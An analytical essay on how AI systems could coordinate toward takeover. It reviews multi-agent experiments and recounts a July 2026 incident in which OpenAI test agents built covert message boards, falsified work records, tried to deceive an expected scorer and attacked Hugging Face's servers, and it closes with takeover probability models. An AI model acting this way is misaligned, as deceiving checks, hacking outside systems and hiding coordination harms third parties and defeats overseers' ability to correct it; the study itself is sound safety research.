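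Teams of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goal better than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical. For the consultancy, a language model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 against the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, partly because single agents refused more tasks. With refusals excluded, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also judged the teams' proposals to be less ethical.

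Dividing the work seems to have been part of the cause. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those that only searched the web or calculated costs contributed without considering ethics. Other agents often ignored those that objected and then stopped including them in emails. In one software run, an agent proposed an article recommendation method that maximised misinformation. The reviewing agent approved it, despite having written a more balanced version itself.

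This is closer to miscoordination than to collusion, because the agents had been trained on the same principles and lost sight of them as a group. But it shows one way a coalition could gain members that don't share its aims. An AI leader could divide a harmful plan into harmless-looking jobs and work around anyone who objected. The experiment doesn't show whether the objectors would have warned a human, since their colleagues were all AI agents. It also doesn't show that the agents would defy humans, because the harmful plans served a client's request.

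The effect also depends heavily on the model. The table shows the team score minus the single-agent score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so a negative number means that teams did worse.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business goal, Opus 4.1 | Business goal, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
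| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethical gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but did not change for news recommendations. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Better training of individual models can therefore help a great deal, but developers would have to test teams separately to know whether it had. Anderson reaches a similar conclusion from incidents outside experiments in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

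### Copies that fight each other

Copies of one model can act against each other when they have different instructions, even though they are the most obvious candidates for a coalition. Anthropic had three copies of the same Claude model work on the same program for four hours, and asked each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about each other. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each of several models.

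With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another copy's work. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended when one copy locked the others out or didn't end at all.

The conflict supports Carlsmith's view that a common origin isn't enough to make copies one agent. It also gives some support to Barten's argument that AI systems with different employers will have different interests. The copies showed no sign of a shared hidden goal, though such a goal might have outweighed their instructions.

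Mythos 5, the most capable model, was much better at making peace. 98% of its runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out. In many of the successful negotiations, the copies apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to settle the matter. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The copy working in the Rust language looked for a test that would seem neutral but that it was likely to win. The losers accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked them to do.

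This contest is a small example of the bargaining that a coalition would need. The rivals agreed on a way to settle their dispute and kept to the result even though it disadvantaged their users and no court could enforce it. But the stakes were low, and the users would probably have wanted the fight to end.

Anthropic also had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. Because they reasoned alike, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Similar reasoning could in theory help copies cooperate instead.

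### Large groups that get in their own way

Other experiments by Anthropic show how much the difficulty of working together depends on the task. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, using a shared forum and checking each other's findings. They built their own tools and began to specialise. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. These totals overstate the benefit of working together, because the group processed about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two approaches were about equally efficient.

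Groups did much worse when their members depended on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. A group of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and a group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both completed few of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem mainly by leaving each other's files alone. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and completed most of their changes. All the games were bad. Making one agent the chief executive made little difference, so choosing a leader may help a coalition less than expected.

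When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity, they all tried to get their own jobs through as fast as possible. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Because the agents behaved so similarly, they all made the same poor decision, which would have been harmless from one agent but brought the system nearly to a standstill.

Groups were also bad at combining what their members knew. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that the others needed. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. Conspiring AI systems would find this harder,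 because they would need to pool what they knew while hiding it from humans.

AI systems in a coalition would also need to recognise false information. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Humans might be able to disrupt a coalition of gullible systems by feeding it false reports, but this seems likely to become harder.

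These failures make a well-organised takeover by the models tested less plausible. They are weaker evidence about future systems, since the newest or most capable models did best in most of the tests. Anthropic doesn't think that coordination follows automatically from intelligence, and Mythos models were sometimes quicker to use force. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and only on Claude models. The tests measure how well agents can coordinate on assigned work, not whether they would want to coordinate against humans.

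### How alike different models are

Copies of one model often make the same choices even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents gave their part of the project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When it asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and come from different developers.

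Models from different developers can still be similar. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also made similar errors even when they came from different developers.

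These results suggest that real models' flaws are partly shared, falling between the two cases in the earlier ten-model example, and that buying models from ten companies provides less protection than ten independent models would. But models that make the same errors on test questions don't necessarily share goals. Two models can misremember the same date because they learned from the same web pages, yet respond quite differently when invited to join a plot.

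Some evidence also suggests that models favour AI-written text. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between products and between scientific papers using descriptions written by humans or by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They mostly chose the items with AI-written descriptions. The models that wrote the descriptions are now old, and the preference may be a matter of style. It also doesn't show that models want to help other AI systems gain power. But if AI systems choose suppliers, fund research or screen job applications, this preference could shift money and influence towards other AI systems, even if none of them intended to form a coalition.

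## The July 2026 OpenAI incident as a test case

In the experiments, researchers decided which agents would meet, how they could communicate and what they should try to do. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed inside OpenAI without anyone planning it. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

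OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

### How the agents found each other

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, 93% were among these 198.

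All the agents fetched software from one shared service. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible realised it could leave notes on the service for other agents, and asked them for ideas. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Agents had used the same service to communicate before. In May an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file, and others found it and added their own notes. Heavy agent traffic brought the service down on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages. After the tests restarted on 7 July, agents built a new message board by a different method in about a day. Another board was active five hours before the main one, but the main board's founder didn't know about it. Erasing the messages had little effect because the agents were still inclined to look for such a channel. OpenAI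 had trained the main model involved while the earlier board was in use.

### Division of labour and leadership

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any solution that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the flags would have passed. The agents spent the next few days trying to get around the check they expected, and attacked another company to do so.

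About ten hours after the main board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the second agent then organised hundreds of agents to try three approaches: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of the agents' work, and interfering with the scoring. On 9 July it issued roughly 20% of all assignments on the board. The agents it assigned often passed parts of their work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the second agent.

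This successor was the closest to a leader, but it never controlled the whole group. Its share of assignments had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into "lanes". The successor contributed some assignments to the attack, but seems to have stopped pursuing it when these produced no results.

The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could announce a HOLD on a shared resource or VETO another agent's plan. Before replacing an absent agent's file, one agent looked up how long others had waited in a similar case and announced a countdown. It went ahead when nobody objected, and the file's owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others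 could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents had adopted signatures by the end of 13 July, although one recipient seems to have trusted a signed message without checking it.

The group did some things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with much more time. But it looked for a general method of deceiving the scorer and never found one. Agents overwrote each other's work, and some confidently predicted patterns in system resets that turned out not to exist. The investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

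### Recruits, sacrifices and refusals

Some of the group's experiments could ruin an agent's own attempt at its task. For example, to learn how scoring worked, an agent could leave a signal that would go off only after it had submitted its answer and stopped running. The agent would gain nothing from this and could fail its task if the signal malfunctioned.

The successor told some agents to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. The recruiters could be insistent. When one agent tried to delay an experiment it had promised to join, another told it that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the flag and the scorer would disqualify it, while the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its gut said not to throw away its remaining budget, but decided to honour the commitment. In an earlier experiment, a volunteer tried something that might crash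 its system and never reported back. The others soon warned everyone not to repeat the test.

This pattern matches the game of joining a revolt, in which a system with little to lose needs only a small chance of success to take part. Agents that thought they were already disqualified had little to lose, and recruiters used this as an argument. Agents that still had something to lose were harder to persuade. The agent that invented the signal removed its own shortly before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

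The attack on Hugging Face spread much like the chain of defections in Granovetter's example. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent gained limited access to Hugging Face's servers and another confirmed that this worked, hundreds more joined, and participation rose above 90%. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack.

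A few agents refused. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it entirely. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes another that called the attack "clearly unethical". Others took part but objected to going past a certain point. One agent had found the login credentials that the group used against Hugging Face. But when another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, the first vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that had asked complied.

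None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 records found at most six in which an agent considered it. Some agents thought reporting was not their task, others saw no way to do it, and some took their concerns to the message board instead. This counts against any defence that relies on informers, but it is weak evidence about what agents would do with an obvious way to report a plot and a reason to use it.

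### What the agents wanted

OpenAI first announced that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to find answers to the test. But *AI Safety* (2026) recounts that later investigation found the agents already knew how to produce the flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could make their results look legitimate. They had a model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it often found several motives in the same agent.

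| What the agent hoped for or was doing | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting its target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. *Deviant Machines* notes that the motive is still contested, because according to Hugging Face's own analysis the agents were looking for solutions. The disagreement matters little for assessing takeover risk, since in both versions the agents were trying to pass a test.

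The agents' deception also served this purpose. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their work. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, which were small trials of a technique that made an agent appear to have run a different command. Agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, but rarely about avoiding detection by people.

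### How training encouraged the behaviour

OpenAI's explanation begins with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident. Attempts to probe off-limits systems also increased during one of these runs.

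OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official tool. In rare cases, agents without this tool improvised their own communication channels, and training reinforced this too. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents carried out most of the attack. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. The incident therefore depended on an unusual combination of impossible tasks, large budgets and a persistent model. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce a model's tendency to break into outside systems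 more than 100-fold. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but developers will also have to run future models without those protections, as OpenAI was doing here.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose in the report.

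An essay in the defence and strategy publication War on the Rocks criticises this arrangement because OpenAI supplied the data and defined the scope, and outside scrutiny began only after the company had detected and framed the incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not disclose the exact instructions it gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the intended weakness and warned them that other approaches would fail.

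Most of the records lack a small part of the agent's activity, and the investigators cannot rule out that they missed falsifications subtler than the ones they found.

Most of the records were far too long for a person to read in full, so the investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under a harmless description. The investigators found no sign that the model lied to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are still fairly reliable. Conclusions about what was absent, such as plans to deceive people, are less reliable, because a biased model could most easily have missed those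 things.

### How close it came to a coalition takeover

The incident shows that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale without a human telling them to. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which later recreated parts of the incident, suggests that this takes very little encouragement. Agents in the experiment began coordinating on a shared message board after a single line in their configuration listed it, with no rule against using it. However, none of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board, so no keys were shared. Agents may therefore start communicating easily but still fail to share what would be most useful.

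There is no evidence that the agents wanted lasting power. They collected credentials and access beyond their immediate needs, and some wanted to make the group more capable in general, but they did this to pass a test that would soon end. The evidence covers only what the agents wrote and did in one week, so it gives little indication of what they would do with a goal that required them to stay in control.

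The group was also much less varied than the coalitions that worry people most. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models came from OpenAI, so the incident hardly tests Barten's expectation that systems with different employers would oppose each other. Under Carlsmith's rule, even the copies of the research model fall somewhere between one agent and many. Some gave up their own chances to help the rest, as parts of a single agent would, while others protected their own scores.

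Different models may not need an agreement to cooperate. On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model, which had different later training, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) found that GLM 5.2, a model from another developer, also cheated in a simulated version of the incident. Its agents rarely expressed ethical reservations during the task, but admitted afterwards that they had cheated and that it was wrong. The researchers had given them an impossible task and a message board that already contained the means to go further, so the test shows only how agents behave once such a board exists. The test also leaves open whether they would cooperate with another company's agents.

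The group was far weaker than a state. It ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained extensive control over parts of the company's systems and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said at a conference in Helsinki in November that no critical data had been stolen, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. His security team had first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of which looked clumsy.

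The agents could not keep themselves running. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven identified in the analysis as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. The attack then faded, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Losing the coordinators may have contributed to the attack's decline, but so many other agents stopped with them that we can't tell from the incident how well such a group would survive without its leaders.

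The human response to the incident is more worrying than the agents' strength. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty linked it to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Wolf said that Hugging Face had to switch to an open model to analyse the attack because safety restrictions prevented it from using closed ones. If agents that made little effort to hide from people went unidentified for a week, a group that did try to hide might have much longer to prepare.

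### Competing interpretations

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident was a major warning, and might be the last because later groups of agents could hide their activity better and companies could cover up the problem. Six months earlier, a typical known case of cheating involved one agent editing a test so that it would pass. She felt that the July incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such a group could draw in newer and more capable models, weaken the systems meant to detect it and gradually gain control of the company's AI development. If governments and armies depended on AI systems by then, the group might be able to seize power.

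"More than halfway" is an impression, based mainly on how the agents cooperated, deceived and pursued ambitious projects. They were much further from having the strength to take over, and there was no sign that they had begun to want lasting control. But in Cotra's scenario, AI agents could gain that strength because the company itself would give them computing power and positions of trust. The scenario could begin with a coalition and end with something closer to a single agent, if the group managed to train each new model to share its goals.

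Michael Morris, who studies the psychology of groups, argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026) that "tribe" describes the agents better than "swarm", because they shared norms, made sacrifices for the group and had institutions that preserved knowledge. He considers this a much more powerful form of cooperation than that of a swarm, such as a flock of birds, in which each member reacts to its neighbours. It may also be harder to disrupt, because a few compromised members can mislead a swarm, whereas these agents had begun to check each other's identities.

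The spread of personal mailboxes on the message board supports Morris. The first one failed because nobody used it. Another agent apparently reinvented the idea some hours later, and others copied it. But Morris also says the behaviour emerged spontaneously, which underrates OpenAI's training for collaboration. The agents were mostly copies of one model, and they often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately. They started with much of the mutual understanding that human tribes have to build up.

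The essay in War on the Rocks warns against reading too many human traits into the agents' behaviour. A system that seeks a good score, finds a shortcut and expects someone to check can hide the shortcut simply because hiding it helps its score, without malice or any wish to rebel. The essay describes this as more troubling in some ways, because deception can then arise without any human-like motive.

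This explains the attack on Hugging Face well, including the elaborate effort to deceive a scorer that wasn't checking. It doesn't explain as well why some agents risked their own scores to help others. But many of those agents thought they had already failed, and training had rewarded collaboration, so even this behavior can be explained without loyalty. A coalition doesn't need members that are loyal in the human sense, however. If training can produce agents that accept losses for a group trying to pass a test, it might also produce agents that do so for a group with a more dangerous goal.

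Others drew more optimistic conclusions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) asks what such agents could achieve on a problem worth solving, given that they sustained coordinated work for days. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in November that the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe was "close to zero", and defended open models as part of the response to AI's risks. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is his personal estimate, and that measuring failures like those in July does not give the probability of a future catastrophe.

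## Estimating how likely it is beside the other two

In his 2024 post *What failure looks like is not an existential risk*, Barten ranked the three scenarios by how likely he thought each was to end in existential catastrophe. He put single-AI takeover first, coalition takeover second, and Christiano's scenario last, at under 0.1% for its two parts combined. He gave no figures for the first two, so the ranking doesn't show whether he thought coalition takeover was nearly as likely to end that way as single-AI takeover or a hundred times less likely.

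There is no scientific way to determine these odds. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) makes this point about p(doom), the usual shorthand for someone's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Rough estimates still help us compare scenarios, because anyone making them has to state what each scenario requires.

### Barten's reasons

Barten considers takeover by a single AI more likely than takeover by a coalition, mainly because he expects AI capability to grow faster than adoption. On this view, a single AI would be able to take over before weaker systems held enough powerful positions to do so together.

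Barten uses the same reasoning against Christiano's scenario. If many AI systems could each take over alone, the first conflict over resources would probably lead one of them to do it. So if AI systems have run the world peacefully for years, each must be far from able to take over, and probably runs less than 1% of the world. People would introduce these systems over decades, and could sue, regulate or replace the ones that caused harm. Barten also points out that extinction would be very hard to cause. Some isolated peoples in the Amazon and on remote islands don't depend on modern technology, so its breakdown alone would not kill them. A permanent dystopia would require the systems to work well together, not fail in different ways.

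The argument from timing is plausible, but it doesn't show that a single system would win. If systems at three companies became able to defeat unaided humans in the same month, each might still be unable to defeat the humans and the other two systems together. The systems might then form a coalition inside laboratories, before AI runs much of the economy. Barten's ranking therefore depends on one system being well ahead of its rivals, as well as on AI capability growing faster than adoption.

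Barten has since described how an AI might attack early without being superintelligent. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025), which he and a co-author published under their forum names, distinguishes a takeover after deployment, in which an AI first gains resources and trust, from a "blitz" that starts in the laboratory. An AI attempting a blitz might be superhuman only at hacking, for instance, and about as good as humans at long-term planning. It might attack despite poor odds because it expects its developers to shut it down or replace it. This possibility makes early attempts by a single AI more likely, but many of them would fail.

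### Replies to the 0.1% figure

One commenter on Barten's post put the chance that Christiano's scenario causes human extinction at about 90%. The commenter argued that powerful systems that greatly change the world and don't care about humans will usually end up destroying them, much as humans have nearly driven chimpanzees extinct without planning to. Barten replied that humanity has also deliberately eradicated a form of life, the smallpox virus, and that deliberate conflict becomes more likely the closer the two sides are in strength.

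The two figures may partly measure different things. The commenter seems to assume that such AI systems already run much of the world, whereas Barten's figure could also include the chance that this never happens. But if extinction is 90% likely in such a world, the overall risk stays below 0.1% only if the chance of that world arising is below about 0.11%. Barten didn't argue that the chance is so low, and most of his reasons concern what would happen in such a world, so the disagreement is largely real.

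Another commenter accepted Barten's premises about weak and poorly coordinated AI systems for the sake of argument, but considered them almost irrelevant. Barten had written that if an AI-run company used too much oxygen, there would be public outcry, lawsuits and time to regulate. The commenter thought this applied only early on, before humans lost practical control of the media and government. After that, AI systems with different goals would negotiate oxygen use among themselves, and human objections would matter only if some of these systems cared about them.

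Barten is more optimistic about bans. He noted that Dutch secondary schools had banned smartphones during lessons, and argued that a society that can act to protect pupils' concentration should be able to act to prevent extinction. Others in the discussion mentioned political polarisation through social media and the spread of automated spam, which people have noticed but done little about. Their examples seem closer to the problem, because a country that removed AI from its companies and army might lose far more than a school does by banning phones.

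After reading the replies, Barten still thought Christiano's scenario was unlikely to end in an existential catastrophe, but he became less confident about setting an upper limit. The 0.1% figure therefore overstates his confidence.

### What surveys have asked

Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. They sent the questions to 135 people in August 2020, and 75 replied. The survey offered five scenarios and an option for anything else:

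- A single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically (part 2 of *What failure looks like*).
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about (part 1).
- Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans.
- People deliberately misuse AI outside such a war.

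The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for other scenarios. These figures add up to less than 100% because each is the middle answer to a separate question. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the single hostile system and both parts of Christiano's scenario.

As a group, the researchers therefore saw no large difference between a single AI and either part of Christiano's scenario, which conflicts with Barten's ranking. But individual respondents disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% put at least three of the options at 10% or less. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. 69% said they had become less worried about the single hostile system since entering the field, possibly because they now expected another kind of catastrophe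 to happen first.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* did not list coalition takeover as an option. Respondents worried about it could have put it under part 2 or under other scenarios, so the survey gives no estimate of its probability. In the discussion of the survey, one of the researchers behind it acknowledged problems with keeping the scenarios mutually exclusive. The survey also defined an AI catastrophe more broadly than some respondents may have realised. The definition included a nuclear war that happened only because nobody had yet built an aligned AI that could have prevented it.

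The survey is now six years old, and newer ones do not fill the gap. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, which collects judgements over several rounds. According to the team's summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. However, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, so the damage that Amodei feared from a swarm of agents would qualify without bringing anyone close to a takeover.

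In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They work on these risks, so their estimates are probably higher than those of AI researchers in general. The question also didn't distinguish between one AI and many, and the published answers can't be divided among the three scenarios.

### One superintelligence or several

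In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine what determines whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They imagine two AI systems that seek power and can improve themselves. The leader wants to disable its rival before the rival can interfere with its plans, and the follower wants to complete a defence first. In the simplest version of their model, the leader wins if

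attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the follower's development is behind the leader's. Suppose the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. The leader can strike on day 6, but the follower cannot be ready before day 63, so a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is instead 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, the follower is ready on day 18, before the leader can strike, and survives. For this second case, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for some uncertainty in each number and get a chance of about 0.3% that only one system is left.

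In another example, someone is confident that the lag will be months and that attacks and defences will take only days. This person's estimates imply at least a 92% chance of a single winner. The figure is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that a lead of a few months could be decisive if attacks are quick.

Defence could become faster relative to attack as both sides invest more. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack succeeds, but with far more investment on both sides the defender may find and repair nearly all the flaws. More competitors also make a single winner less likely, because an attacker has to defeat all of them. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself first, because a stronger rival may be about to attack.

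Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer for humans than one. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single winner would then probably be misaligned, while about 10% of a large population would be aligned and could speak up for humans. Small states also gain influence by joining alliances with stronger ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that long wars between AI systems could harm humans, and that this might reverse their conclusion.

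In the earlier model of power shares, however, an aligned minority of this size may be too small to prevent a takeover. If AI systems hold 60% of all power and misaligned ones hold nine tenths of that, the misaligned systems have 54% and could win if they all joined forces. Humans would need some of them to stay out or change sides. The example also assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others', which is doubtful if developers use similar methods. A commenter similarly thought it unlikely that exactly one AI in ten would be friendly.

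The model of attack and defence also leaves out the central question about coalitions, because it assumes that AI systems don't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption with Fearon's reasons for war. They expect the leader to gain from breaking any agreement, so the follower has no reason to make concessions. If AI systems could make agreements they couldn't break, several of them might act like one system with a compromise goal, as the same commenter suggested. The model can therefore help estimate how likely several strong systems are to survive, but not whether they would turn on humans together.

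### A worked estimate

The following numbers are invented to show how the estimates depend on each other. Let s be the chance that no single AI system gains a decisive advantage first. A coalition takeover then requires three more things. A set of AI systems must be strong enough to win together (0.7), its members must want to take over (0.2), and they must manage to act together (0.5). The probability of a coalition takeover is

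s × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07 × s

If one system does gain a decisive advantage first, suppose there is a 20% chance that it seizes control. The probability of a single-AI takeover is then

(1 − s) × 0.2

Suppose gradual loss of control happens in 5% of the cases where no single system pulls ahead and no coalition takes over.

| s | Coalition takeover | Single-AI takeover | Gradual loss of control |
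|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 4.2% | 8% | 2.8% |
| 0.74 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 6.3% | 2% | 4.2% |

At s = 0.6, a single AI is about twice as likely to take over as a coalition, which matches Barten's order. At s = 0.9, a coalition is about three times as likely as a single AI, which becomes the least likely of the three scenarios. The two are equally likely when s is about 0.74. Two people who fully agree about the motives and abilities of AI systems could therefore rank the scenarios differently if only one of them expects a close race between developers.

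The ranking also depends on the other numbers. If the chance that the members want to take over is 0.4 instead of 0.2, a coalition takeover becomes twice as likely, and it becomes more likely than a single-AI takeover once s exceeds about 0.59. But a change in s affects the ranking more than most other changes do, because it makes one scenario more likely and the other less likely.

With these numbers, the combined probability of the two kinds of takeover falls from 12.2% to 8.3% as s rises from 0.6 to 0.9. This fits Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for several superintelligences, but only because a coalition is less likely to take over when it has the chance (7%) than a single AI is (20%). If copying, shared training or secret agreements made coordination easy, the advantage of having several superintelligences could disappear.

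### Will one developer pull ahead?

Rivals have often caught up with the leading developer within months. OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model with similar results on many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. These estimates predate the models of 2026, but they suggest that developers have found it hard to keep an advance to themselves.

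A short lag in time can still mean a large gap in ability. Only months separated Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from an early version of Mythos Preview, but METR's estimate of the length of task each could complete half the time rose from about five hours to at least 16. Both are Anthropic models, so the figures measure the pace of progress rather than Anthropic's lead over other developers. But at that pace, a developer a few months behind could have a system limited to much shorter tasks.

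Bostrom illustrates in *Superintelligence* how acceleration could turn a lead into a decisive advantage. One project is six months ahead of the next. Each needs nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, while its rival, which started in month 6, does not begin rapid improvement until month 15. If the rival were only two months behind, it would begin rapid improvement in month 11, before the leader had finished. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that this acceleration makes no difference in their simple model, because only the time needed for attack and defence counts. But they leave open whether relative capability would matter in a real conflict, and it seems very likely that it would.

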